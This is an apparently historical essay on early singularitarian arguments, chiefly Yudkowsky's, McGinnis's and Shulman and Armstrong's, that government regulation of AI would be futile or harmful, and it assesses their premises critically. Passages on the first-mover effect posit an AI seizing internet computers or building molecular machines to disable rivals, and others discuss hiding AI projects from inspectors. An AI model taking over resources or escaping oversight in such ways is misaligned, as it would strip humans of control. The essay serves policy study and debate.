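# Early singularitarian arguments that regulating AI would be futile or harmful

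## Who the singularitarians were and how the question of regulating AI arose

Between about 2000 and 2015, many people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence argued that governments could do nothing useful about it. Some held that no law could stop or steer the research, others that laws would make it more dangerous, and several held both views. The most committed of them called themselves singularitarians, meaning people who expected smarter-than-human intelligence to transform the world and wanted to help bring it about safely. They called the moment when such an intelligence first appears "the Singularity."

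### The Singularity Institute and its neighbours

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then aged 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On its tax forms the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 it began work on a new programming language for building such an AI, but cancelled the project two years later. The institute, now known as MIRI, describes its founding goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky, its main writer on regulation, therefore had a stake in whether AI was regulated, because he hoped to build it.

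The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, received money from the investor Peter Thiel, and from 2006 ran a conference called the Singularity Summit. A separate organisation, Singularity University, bought the conference in December 2012. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the following month to end the confusion between the two names, as MIRI (2013) explained.

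Much of the early discussion took place on mailing lists. The extropians list belonged to an older movement that began with the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The philosopher Max More co-founded the magazine, which grew into the Extropy Institute, a group devoted to using technology to overcome human biological limits. A second list, SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), opened in February 2000 for people who wanted to discuss superintelligent AI and the risk of human extinction. Some people belonged to both lists. When Yudkowsky finished a draft of his first long work on AI safety, he announced it to the extropians, and the table of contents in Yudkowsky (2001), *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, already had a minus sign beside "Regulation".

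Two better-known figures stood somewhat apart. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, had reached a wide audience with *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He expected people to merge with machines gradually, adding computing to their own minds until the two were no longer distinct. Ben Goertzel was an AI researcher and the chief technology officer of the company Webmind. He praised Yudkowsky's work warmly in 2001 and served as the institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010, but he ran his own AGI project, OpenCog, and held his own views on policy. In 2012 he published a paper asking whether humanity should build a "global AI nanny" to delay the Singularity until people understood it better.

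### AGI, seed AI and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Sotala and Yampolskiy contrast it with "narrow" systems that handle a single domain such as chess.

A seed AI is an AI designed to improve its own design repeatedly. Each improvement makes it slightly better at designing AI, so the next may come sooner or go further. Takeoff refers to how fast this process runs once the AI reaches roughly human level. A soft takeoff takes months or years, whereas Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a hard takeoff as taking weeks or hours. He recommended planning for a hard takeoff because it was more dangerous, and he also thought it was more likely.

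Much of the pessimism about government follows from the assumption that takeoff will be hard. During a soft takeoff, a government can respond to events by writing a rule. If takeoff is hard, the rule has to be in force beforehand and bind every project on Earth, since the first project to escape the rule would decide the outcome.

Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI that reliably acts for human benefit, and for the project of designing one. He ruled out any design that depended on the AI being unintelligent, misinformed or confined, because a mind far above the human level would overcome all three limits. The AI therefore had to want to be friendly. On this view, safety depended on how well the designers understood the AI, so an outside inspector could check little.

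### What Bill Joy asked for

The public argument over control began with Bill Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, who was not part of the movement. He met Kurzweil at a conference in the autumn of 1998, heard him argue that intelligent robots were a near-term prospect, and came away alarmed. The magazine *Wired* published his resulting essay in its April 2000 issue.

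Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, treated genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics as a single problem because the products of all three might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a self-copying machine or germ can multiply out of control. Joy thought computers powerful enough for a human-level robot might exist by 2030. He rejected two ways of escaping the danger. Colonising space would abandon most people, and the danger might follow the colonists. Defensive shields against rogue replicators would be about as dangerous as the replicators. He instead proposed what he called relinquishment, deliberately giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies, even if that meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

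Joy modeled his proposal for the new technologies on the ban on biological weapons. The United States had given up these weapons unilaterally, reasoning that rogue states and terrorists could easily copy what had taken great effort to invent. Treaties in 1972 and 1993 extended the ban to other countries and to chemical weapons. Under his proposal, inspectors would verify compliance in laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle on colleagues who broke it. Joy admitted that people would resist losing privacy and trade secrets.

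Joy also admitted that the new technologies would be harder to control than the atom bomb. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology had been reasonably easy to separate, and instruments could detect tests and radioactivity. The new technologies were commercial from the start. Individuals or small groups could misuse them without large facilities or rare materials, and ideas, unlike uranium, "can be freely copied". Joy concluded that work should stop before the knowledge existed, while his critics concluded from nearly the same facts that stopping was impossible.

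### The replies

Markoff (2000) reported on Joy's essay on 13 March, before most people could buy the magazine, and called Joy an "unlikely prophet". By the next day the extropians had a thread titled "Luddites are everywhere!". Its first poster thought the essay was "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and was puzzled only that Joy had written it. More (2000) replied that he had not read the essay yet. Clements (2000) had read it and expected it to be "a watershed event".

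More gave his full answer in May, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which argues first that relinquishment cannot work and then that it is unethical. More argued that six billion people will never all agree to forgo technologies that promise cures, wealth and military power. He added that the world had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which are frightening and comparatively easy to detect. (This example is weaker than he supposed, because decades of effort have kept the number of nuclear-armed states in single figures.) He put the chance of successful global relinquishment at "practically zero".

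More's ethical argument was that if only some people relinquish a technology, they will be the careful ones, so a partial ban works by "disarming the responsible" and leaves power with the hateful and the authoritarian. He thought open societies should instead speed up development and concentrate on defences. He also argued that delay would lead to deaths, since disease and ageing kill people every day whom biotechnology might save. He went further than most of his allies would have when he wrote that even if relinquishment did improve humanity's odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for someone who values the free search for knowledge. That last claim rests on values, so evidence about how well treaties work could not settle it.

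In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) said that he shared Joy's fears and regularly defended him against people who thought the dangers fanciful, though he is often remembered as Joy's opposite. He objected that Joy's remedy was too broad. He saw no single nanotechnology programme to close, for instance, because the field had grown out of a general trend towards smaller components, pursued in many projects with different goals. He argued that abandoning such a wide field would push the work underground, where it would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", and would leave the least responsible practitioners with a monopoly on the expertise.

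Kurzweil did support "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, under which engineers would give up building devices that can replicate in the natural environment. Another was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions, so that every copy would have to fetch its code from a secure central server. He also wanted regulatory bodies to oversee the field and police to use computer-assisted surveillance. This is a fairly full programme of government control, but Kurzweil drew his proposed limits from nanotechnology and offered no equivalent for AI.

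Michael Dertouzos, an MIT computer scientist who doubted that faster chips would lead to smarter machines, raised a different objection. He argued that people cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so they cannot choose in advance which technologies to forgo. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* relayed his argument under the joking label "relinquishment-regarded-as-harmful dept."

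The movement never settled on one view of regulation. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who also expected superintelligent machines, argued for regulating them in these same years. By the end of the period, Sotala, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, and Yampolskiy listed regulation among the most promising responses for the medium term.

### Futile or harmful

The replies to Joy contain two claims that people often confuse. One is that regulation would be futile because research would continue regardless of the law. The other is that regulation would be harmful because the attempt would leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. A futile law may do no damage beyond the wasted effort, while a law that works exactly as written may still do harm, for example by obliging every laboratory to adopt the same bad safety design. Yudkowsky treated the two questions separately in his 2001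 policy chapter, first judging relinquishment all but impossible and then asking what a failed attempt would do.

The argument that regulation would be harmful usually depended on the argument that it would be partly futile, because it would constrain only some developers. The responsible developers More described would be at a disadvantage only if the law constrained them but not their rivals. A law that constrained everyone or no one would not have this effect.

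Whether control can work also depends on its aim. Joy wanted certain technologies never to exist, and a single defector anywhere defeats that aim. A government that wants to slow projects down, inspect them or make their owners pay for accidents can succeed even if some projects escape its control. Arguments that were strong against relinquishment in 2000 therefore do not automatically apply to licensing or safety testing, although the people who made them often wrote as if they did.

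Four factual premises carried most of the weight.

1. Small teams with cheap hardware can build advanced AI. This supports the claim of futility, because inspectors need something large enough to find. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, made the same point about nanotechnology, which he thought hard to regulate because it needs neither rare isotopes nor big, recognisable factories.

2. Nobody can control software once it exists. This too supports futility. Even an AGI that cost a fortune to develop would be cheap to copy, so a regulator who arrived after the first success would be too late.

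3. Bans drive research underground or abroad. Here the two claims meet. If the work merely moves, the ban has failed, and if it moves to people who care less about safety, the ban has also done damage. The damage depends on who the new researchers are and how far behind they start, which More and Kurzweil asserted rather than showed.

4. Regulators are too slow or too incompetent. Slowness makes a rule futile, since the technology has changed by the time the rule takes effect. Incompetence makes it harmful, because officials who do not understand AI may compel the people who do to build it badly.

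## The case that AI research could not be stopped

Yudkowsky set out the fullest version of the futility argument in 2001, in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*. He argued that the falling price of computing power, a trend few people disputed, would eventually bring AI within reach of people whom no law could bind. By 2011 he and others had added that a ban fails if even one capable group ignores it, and that an AI project is easier to hide than a bomb programme.

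### The descending line

In March 2001 a single chip did about a billion operations a second, and Yudkowsky expected that figure to keep doubling every couple of years, a trend known as Moore's law. The computing power available to an average research project would grow faster than the speed of a single chip, because projects could run many chips in parallel, and the combined power of all the computers on the internet would grow faster still.

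Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence a researcher needs to build AI as a falling line. Others who thought about the Singularity usually pictured a rising curve of computing power, with someone building AI once the curve reached the power of a human brain. In Yudkowsky's picture, the line was far above human ability in 2001, but it falls as computers improve, because a programmer with more computing power can use cruder methods. Below the line is a row of peaks, one for each of the best AI projects of the day. Eventually the line touches the highest peak, and that project builds AI.

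On this argument, a law that closes the leading AI projects would delay AI and change who builds it, but would not prevent it. As computing improves, building AI becomes easier, until the most capable of the remaining projects can do it, and those projects are run by people who ignored the law. To prevent AI altogether, governments would have to halt progress in computing.

Yudkowsky argued that the ability to build AI would reach noncompliant nations first, then noncompliant factions, then "a lone hacker in a basement". After that, he thought AI might arise by accident on a parallel computer with a thousand times the power of a human brain, or on a global network with a million times that power.

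Yudkowsky thought a lone hacker might build the first AI only if governments had already held back every larger and better-funded group for many years. Later, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he doubted that AI would be easy when somebody finally built it. He reasoned that several parties would be making a tremendous effort, and that one of them would succeed soon after such an effort became enough. This weakens the case that regulation would be futile more than he acknowledged, since inspectors can find an effort on that scale far more easily than a person working alone.

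### How long the line would take to fall

Yudkowsky puts no date on any of this in his policy chapter, but his figures allow a rough calculation. Sotala and Yampolskiy give two estimates of the brain's computing capacity: 10¹⁴ operations a second, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and around 10¹⁷, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A chip that starts at 10⁹ needs log₂(10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁹), or 16.6, doublings to reach Moravec's figure, which takes about 33 years at two years per doubling. Reaching Bostrom's figure takes 26.6 doublings, or about 53 years. The table adds the supercomputer that IBM had announced for 2005 and a faster schedule of one doubling every 18 months.

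| What one chip would have to match | Operations a second | Doublings from 10⁹ | Year reached, doubling every 2 years | Year reached, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's brain estimate | 10¹⁴ | 16.6 | 2034 | 2026 |
| IBM's planned supercomputer | 10¹⁵ | 19.9 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Bostrom's brain estimate | 10¹⁷ | 26.6 | 2054 | 2041 |

The two brain estimates in this calculation differ by a factor of a thousand, which alone moves the date by twenty years. Sotala and Yampolskiy also warn that nobody can reliably convert the "operations" in such estimates into the units used to measure supercomputers. The calculation also assumes that Moore's law holds for decades. The law professor John McGinnis thought it would, but in 2010 he could cite an Intel projection only as far as 2029.

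A more serious omission is the computing needed to create the AI. The brain estimates describe what it takes to run one mind. Finding the right program, or training a system until it works, may take vastly more. Yudkowsky's own extreme case is natural selection, which produced human intelligence with no understanding at all but used a "ridiculous amount" of brute computation to do so. A hacker who relied on brute force would need a share of that larger amount, so the date on which a desktop machine matches a brain is a poor guide to when the hacker would have enough computing power.

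The table also shows a gap of 26 to 36 years between the largest machines and the cheapest. IBM's planned computer would have passed Moravec's figure in 2005, while a single chip would not match that computer until between 2031 and 2041. In 2008 Yudkowsky dismissed controls on supercomputers with the remark that "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". But if the first AI needs a machine of the largest class, a government that controls only such machines could delay it by decades, although the control would eventually stop working.

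### Hardware or insight

Yudkowsky answered that AI might not need the largest machines. In the 2008 chapter he called it "an extremely questionable assumption" that big computers make AI possible. He suggested that futurists talk about hardware because they can plot it on a graph, whereas nobody can plot progress in understanding intelligence. He noted that the human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the prefrontal cortex six times, yet humans can do vastly more. He took this as a sign that software matters more than hardware.

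Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, made this the Singularity Institute's official position. They suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" that would need new insight, and they thought most of the AI field agreed. They also thought hardware might advance faster than software, so that by the time somebody had the right program, there could be enough surplus computers for its owner to run many copies at high speed almost immediately.

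If building AI mainly requires a new insight, inspectors have nothing to measure. Controls on nuclear weapons focus on plutonium and enriched uranium, which are rare and can be produced only in large installations. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the raw material of AI was already in wristwatches, mobile phones and dishwashers, and that only missing knowledge separated the world from danger. He asked readers to imagine that lumps of enriched uranium had been powering cars and ships everywhere before the physicist Leo Szilard first thought of the chain reaction. In that world, Szilard's idea alone would have made ordinary engines a source of bomb material.

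The two halves of the argument do not fully support each other. If AI depends on a new insight, cheaper computers do not by themselves bring a lone hacker closer to building it, because the hacker must still discover the insight or read it in a journal. If raw computing power can substitute for insight, the owners of the biggest machines will build AI first, and a government can find them. The case against hardware controls is strong if a small group can succeed by cleverness on ordinary machines, but much weaker if AI requires both cleverness and enormous machines. Neither the 2001 nor the 2008 version examined that second possibility closely.

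Some people in the same circles thought governments could stop the line from falling. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument by the essayist Gwern Branwen that Moore's law depends on a few expensive chip factories, which nobody could build in secret and which regulators could easily target. The programmer Anthony Berglas went further and proposed reducing the power of new processors and destroying existing ones, but later concluded that nobody could effectively restrict hardware. Yudkowsky had treated a halt to Moore's law as a "planetwide shift away from computing technology", but slowing down a handful of factories is a smaller task. His remark about dishwashers does not rebut Branwen's argument, because the chips in dishwashers would not get any faster.

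### The attack on "we"

Joy had written throughout his essay that "we" must relinquish dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky objected that no such "we" existed, because humanity was not that united. If it were, people could use that unity to end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy, both of which he thought would be much easier than relinquishment. The most he could imagine was the United States and most other nations adopting a policy against AI. The remaining nations would continue AI research, and the line would keep falling everywhere.

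Before anyone claimed they could turn the whole planet away from computing, he wanted to see them get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. If governments could not give up something so frightening and of so little everyday value, they would hardly give up computers.

Yudkowsky set this demanding test because opponents of AI and nanotechnology wanted to stop anyone from ever developing them. He put both in a class he called "catalytic", where merely keeping a technology rare would count as failure. He accepted that public opposition might work against a technology like human cloning, because opponents only have to keep it rare. A strong enough backlash could leave cloning secretive, expensive and confined to a few countries.

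The nuclear case is imperfect evidence about AI. States have been much more willing to promise not to build a weapon, which gives up only a prospect, than to give up bombs they already have, which exposes them to rivals who may have kept theirs. This willingness is why so few states have nuclear weapons. The nuclear case does show that governments have never achieved complete, worldwide abstention from a weapon of great military value, which is all that Yudkowsky's argument against Joy required.

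### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky built on his complaint about "we" by classifying plans for reducing risk according to how many people must cooperate.

- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because one defector or a small group can defeat it catastrophically.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large existing group, such as a legislature, the voters of a country or the countries in the United Nations.
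- A local strategy needs one concentration of talent, will and money large enough for a specific task.

He considered unanimous strategies unworkable, though he noted that people kept proposing them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but they take decades and a lot of luck, and history books are misleading because they mainly record the movements that won. Local strategies are usually the most practical. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but still "vastly easier" than changing the politics of the whole world.

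He then sorted policies towards technology in the same way. Speeding up a good technology is local, since anyone can do it. Slowing down a dangerous one is majoritarian and difficult. Halting one tends to require unanimity, so he called it impossible. Because he treated slowing and halting separately, his scheme rules out Joy's proposal but not a treaty or law that buys time.

Which kind of strategy AI requires depends on what AIs turn out to be able to do. Yudkowsky described four situations.

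| Can one hostile AI cause a global catastrophe? | What can Friendly AIs do about it? | Strategy required |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot | A majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones | Majoritarian |
| The first AI cannot | One Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can fend off any number of hostile ones | Local and easy |
| The first AI past some threshold can | If that first AI is Friendly, it can prevent or defeat hostile ones | Local and very difficult |
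| Yes, even if Friendly AIs try to stop it | No AI can stop researchers from building one AI after another | Unanimous, and so impossible |

He conceded that law could do real good in the majoritarian situation. A legislature could require researchers to publish their plans for keeping AI Friendly, or penalise those whose AIs caused damage. Some researchers would break the rules or make mistakes, but the world could withstand the damage as long as most AIs were Friendly. He compared this situation with human society before nuclear and biological weapons, when criminals could do harm but not destroy everyone.

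If a treaty binds 99 of the 100 groups capable of building AI, but the hundredth can destroy humanity, the treaty only delays the catastrophe. In the fourth situation the danger never ends, because each new project carries a risk of catastrophe, and if projects continue, one will eventually cause it. Yudkowsky added that whether a lone defector can do this much damage depends on what kinds of AI are possible, which people can no more change by voting than they can change the speed of light.

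The defector argument grows stronger as computing gets cheaper. Suppose each capable group independently has a 99 per cent chance of obeying a ban. With ten such groups, the chance that all of them obey is about 90 per cent. With a hundred it is 37 per cent, and with a thousand it is about one in 23,000. A ban that would probably hold while only a few states can build AI would almost certainly fail once thousands of companies and hobbyists can. Yudkowsky had made a related remark in 2001. He thought that if computing power were so plentiful that care over Friendliness slowed a project down, humanity might survive ten competing first-rank projects but not a hundred.

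He thought the third situation was the most likely, and he called its central feature the first-mover effect, meaning that the future depends mainly on the character of whichever AI first crosses some threshold. He gave examples of how small the lead might be. In one, an AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival, builds molecular machines six hours before the rival does, and uses them to shut the rival down. In another, the first AI takes over the computers on the internet and keeps other AIs off them. He observed that humans were also first movers, only slightly ahead of chimpanzees in evolutionary terms.

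The first-mover effect makes the defector more dangerous, but it also means that one careful group could solve the problem for everybody by building a Friendly AI before anyone else builds a hostile one. The group would have to succeed at the first attempt, but it would not need a treaty or the world's consent. This was the Singularity Institute's own plan, so the classification that made government action look futile also made the institute's work look essential. That is a reason to examine the assumptions carefully, although it does not make them false.

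### Hiding an AI project

In the institute's 2010 paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in a single sentence that a restrictive global treaty would be "difficult to enforce" ("very difficult" in MIRI's web version) because AI promised such large benefits and such an advantage over competitors. Later in the paper they listed methods of international cooperation and ways to avoid an arms race among the subjects that deserved research, so they had not ruled out diplomacy altogether.

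McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, added the argument that AI research is easy to hide. McGinnis taught law at Northwestern University and did not belong to the institute, but he agreed with it that relinquishment was infeasible. Building a nuclear bomb takes a few known technologies, extensive infrastructure and resources that few groups other than states have. There might be many routes to strong AI, some still undiscovered, and McGinnis wrote that "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage". Institutions no richer than colleges were already doing it. The cases of Iran and North Korea seemed to him to show that international bodies could not reliably verify limits even on nuclear weapons, so he thought they had no hope of verifying limits on AI. He also doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents.

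He also argued against Joy's proposal for a scientists' oath. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they would not share Joy's fears. For those who did take it, their governments, which wanted better computers for defence, might not let them keep it, and private industry would pay them well to break it. Even a sincere scientist would struggle to comply, because nobody can predict which discoveries will lead to advanced AI. This last objection is the hardest to answer, and it applies to any rule that forbids kinds of research rather than the building of particular systems.

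The garage argument moves too quickly from doing AI research to building advanced AI. A student can do useful work on rockets in a garage without being able to launch a satellite from it. McGinnis showed that people could study AI cheaply in 2010, but nobody knew then how much advanced AI would cost to build. He was careful to limit some of his claims to "current levels of technology", and that qualification matters a great deal if the most capable systems turn out to need expensive machinery.

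The economist James Miller also compared AGI to nuclear weapons, as Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise his view. He thought AGI would need much less infrastructure, and that most states would break a treaty against it because they could pursue it in secret. He feared that the mere suspicion that a rival was close to AGI could provoke a nuclear first strike. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that secrecy would be so easy, because research at the leading edge of technology tends to require major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect.

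Shulman and Armstrong (2011) made the most careful comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Carl Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute. The two agreed that AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware, so verifying an agreement would require extremely intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers in every participating country. But they also argued that states had more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. Other states can tolerate one more nuclear power because deterrence has been stable and existing nuclear powers protect their allies. A state that sets off an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement by AI, puts everyone at risk, either from an accident or from the military dominance of whoever controls the result.

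They concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. They thought an outright ban would probably require strong evidence of very high risk in the near term. They saw more promise in an agreement that would prevent an arms race, allow slower and safer development, and share the benefits, and they added that early AI systems might help enforce the rules. This position was far from the claim that control was futile, and it came from within the institute only a year after the paper that had discussed treaties in a single, discouraging sentence.

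The garage argument addressed only the difficulty of detecting a project. Inspectors would also have to recognise what the project was doing, which can be hard whatever its size. An article on arms control in the online magazine War on the Rocks recounts a comparison by the scholars Vaynman and Volpe between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, so finding one does not establish a violation. AI resembles the fermenter in this respect. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Ben Goertzel and a co-author, who argued that no clear line separates AGI from narrow AI and that attempts to draw one had failed. An inspector might therefore find every large computer in a country and still not know which were running forbidden research.

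### What depends on a hard takeoff

Several of these steps hold only if AI can quickly leap far ahead of everyone. Yudkowsky's most mathematical reason for expecting such a leap borrows from nuclear physics. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to *k* further improvements. If *k* is 0.9994, one initial improvement sets off a chain of about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994), or 1,667, improvements before dying out. If *k* is 1.0006, the chain never ends. A tiny increase in the AI's ability therefore turns modest progress into unlimited growth.

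The sum shows that growth could change its character suddenly, but not that it would be fast. At *k* = 1.0006, the number of improvements in each round doubles about every 1,150 rounds. That is 48 days if a round takes an hour, but 96 years if a round takes a month because the AI must wait for experiments or new chips. The value of *k* may also fall as the AI uses up the easiest improvements, a problem the institute's 2010 paper acknowledged. Yudkowsky admitted in the 2008 chapter that his expectation of sharp jumps did not rest on a precise calculation from a confirmed theory.

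The claim that one defector is fatal rests on this assumption. If takeoff is soft, a group that breaks the rules only adds one more dangerous AI to a world that already has many. The first-mover effect also disappears, since a lead of three days is worth little when the race takes years. Shulman and Armstrong's point about punishment depends on speed too. The world can impose sanctions on a state it catches building bombs, but a state that has secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them. In a slow takeoff, it would still be vulnerable when other states found out.

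The argument from falling hardware prices does not depend on a hard takeoff. If computers keep getting cheaper and there is no other obstacle to building AI, a permanent ban must eventually fail, however gradually AI develops. Telling forbidden research from permitted research is also equally hard in a hard or a soft takeoff. The argument from secrecy depends partly on a hard takeoff. A project can start small and hidden either way, but in a soft takeoff it has to keep running, and probably keep growing, for months or years before it becomes dangerous, which gives other states more time to find it.

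A takeoff may not be purely soft or hard. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe one that stays soft for ten years and then turns hard after a hardware breakthrough. A country's laws could work well for those ten years and then stop working.

Yudkowsky justified planning for the hard case by comparing it to building a bridge for trucks, which will also carry cars. An AI designed to stay Friendly through a sudden leap should stay Friendly through a slow rise, and he said he would switch to a majoritarian strategy if no sharp jumps appeared. This reasoning is sound for engineers but works less well as advice to governments. By his own account, majoritarian strategies take decades to build, so a country that waited to see whether takeoff was soft would have lost the time it needed to prepare the law.

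## The case that regulators would be too slow, choose the wrong rules and do harm

Yudkowsky expected regulation to do more harm than good even if a government could find every AI project and make it obey, because he thought officials would order researchers to build AI in unsafe ways. He made this argument in the same 2001 policy chapter, but it does not depend on his claim that nobody could stop the research. If he was right, better enforcement would make things worse, because an effective agency would impose its mistakes on every laboratory.

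### "Unbreakable" rules

In 2001 most public discussion of AI safety was about restraining machines, usually on the model of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm humans and require them to obey orders. Yudkowsky had heard many proposals to make some feature of AI design compulsory, always one meant to be "unbreakable", "nonremovable" or otherwise absolute. He thought people liked these proposals because absolute rules are reassuring. He expected Congress, or any committee, to enforce whichever guidelines sounded most plausible.

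He thought the proposals reflected what he called the adversarial attitude, the belief that an AI will naturally want to dominate and that its designers must restrain it. He argued that people have this drive because evolution favoured it, and that an AI need not share it. He worried instead about an AI with the wrong goals, which he believed no restraint would hold for long.

Yudkowsky also thought an unbreakable rule might remove the features that make an AI safe. In his own design, the AI treats its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence of what they meant, not as final orders. If a programmer describes a goal badly, the AI can work out that something is wrong. A legislator who wants obedience would see this as a loophole, because the AI may depart from the words it was given, but closing the loophole would make the programmer's mistake permanent. He expected almost every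 feature of his design to look like a loophole to someone worried about rebellious machines.

He based this forecast on the proposals he had come across and did not examine any agency's record. He allowed that Congress might come to understand the theory, but wanted to see that happen before anyone relied on it. The forecast also depends on his own theory of safety being correct, which nobody could test in 2001. Sotala and Yampolskiy found general agreement that outside constraints are useless against a truly superintelligent AI but might gain time with weaker ones. A crude rule requiring developers to confine their systems could therefore do some good for years before it failed.

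### What a court could check

Even if lawmakers adopted the right theory, Yudkowsky doubted that they could enforce it. He contrasted AI with nanotechnology, where the Foresight Institute's guidelines recommended encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check a design for this encryption. Inspectors could also check some features of a Friendly AI, though with more difficulty. But its safety would also depend on whether the programmers had deceived themselves when they explained its goals to it, and he could think of no way to inspect that.

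He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into self-contained parts so that changing one does not break the others. Programmers who understand the idea already try to do this, and those who don't can be forced only to write code that "looks modular, but probably isn't". He thought AI was especially prone to this problem because its history was full of systems whose makers boasted of an architecture like the human brain's, when the systems could not compete with an earthworm.

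Yudkowsky concluded that if a court could objectively verify obedience to a law, obeying that law would not guarantee a Friendly AI. A court could check that an AI had an off switch, for example, but the switch would not guarantee that the AI was Friendly. A law could simply require the AI to be Friendly, but a court could not tell whether a developer had complied until the AI was running, and after a hard takeoff that would be too late.

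Yudkowsky's point about verification is weak because he demands a guarantee. Building codes make collapses rarer, though they do not guarantee that no building will collapse. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubted that any method could guarantee Friendliness and looked for ways to improve the odds. Both were sceptical of government control, but regulation could meet their standard more easily than Yudkowsky's. Leaving researchers alone guarantees nothing either, so the fair comparison is between the odds with a law and the odds without one. Yudkowsky asserted that a law would worsen the odds, but his point about verification does not show this.

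He did see a use for informal pressure from people who understood the theory and could judge freely how well a project was doing. Lists of design features, test problems and performance measures would help them, as long as nobody treated the lists as sufficient. But a project that does not care what its peers think can ignore this pressure.

### Freezing an unfinished theory

Yudkowsky did not want Congress to enact his own theory either. He expected to improve it, and thought that giving any theory official status would be "poisonous to continued progress". Researchers who found a flaw would then have to win a political fight as well as a scientific argument. He also objected on ethical grounds to anyone claiming power over others because of a bright idea, since that justification fails as soon as a second person uses it.

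Yudkowsky's later work supports him here. His institute met several outside critics in October 2013, and Open Philanthropy published the transcript as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). When asked about his next steps, Yudkowsky said that he needed to describe "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI". If a law had enacted his 2001 design, it would have imposed on everyone a theory that he still considered unfinished twelve years later.

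This is a strong objection to writing a particular design into law, but regulation can take other forms. A law can require developers to show evidence that a system is safe and let them choose the method, or it can let an agency revise the technical rules as knowledge improves. Political influence can distort these arrangements too, but they do not commit everyone to one theory.

### Would the ablest researchers be the most careful?

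Yudkowsky argued that AI could be made safe without government involvement because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness. He preferred to trust this selection process over a committee of "elderly but distinguished scientists". He doubted that a committee that could not work out how to build AI would do better at making it Friendly.

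This works only if talent matters more than money in deciding who leads, people who are good at building AI are also good at making it safe, and those people want to spend time on safety. Yudkowsky gave some reasons for the first two conditions. He thought that with the computers of 2001, building AI took more genius than making it Friendly, so anyone who could build it should be able to make it Friendly. But he wrote that this would change as computers improved, and that if funding mattered more than intelligence, safety would depend on how widely a workable theory had spread among researchers.

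He had less to say about whether they would want to. He wrote that he would "expect—and hope" that the projects closest to a hard takeoff would be those deliberately aiming for one, and that these would tend to take Friendliness seriously. He estimated that Friendliness would take at most a tenth as many hours of programming as the rest of the AI, so a careless rival would gain little speed by leaving it out. He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that developers could evolve an AI by brute force. In that world, a project that skipped Friendliness would win.

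By 2013 he no longer sounded confident about the field's motives. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy, he said that a reasonable level of concern was "way, way beyond the level of concern we currently observe in AI projects". Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, added that the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of existing techniques, very different from a system designed for safety from the ground up. If so, a careful project would be slower than its rivals, and competition would discourage care. Two researchers at the meeting, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, doubted that safety had to be built in from the start, which would make it easier to add.

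Much of the case against regulation depends on the assumption that the most capable researchers will also be the most careful, and Yudkowsky never showed that this was true. Hibbard attacked the assumption early on. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003) calls the institute's disregard for the political process "a fundamental error".

### When a review board would help

Yudkowsky offered a test for proposals to put a board of eminent scientists in charge of safety. At least one leading project must be less competent than the board, or the board cannot help anyone. This does not require the board to understand Friendliness better than the best researchers, or even the average ones. The benefit to the less competent project must also outweigh the "chaos" the board causes by enforcing its ideas on all the others.

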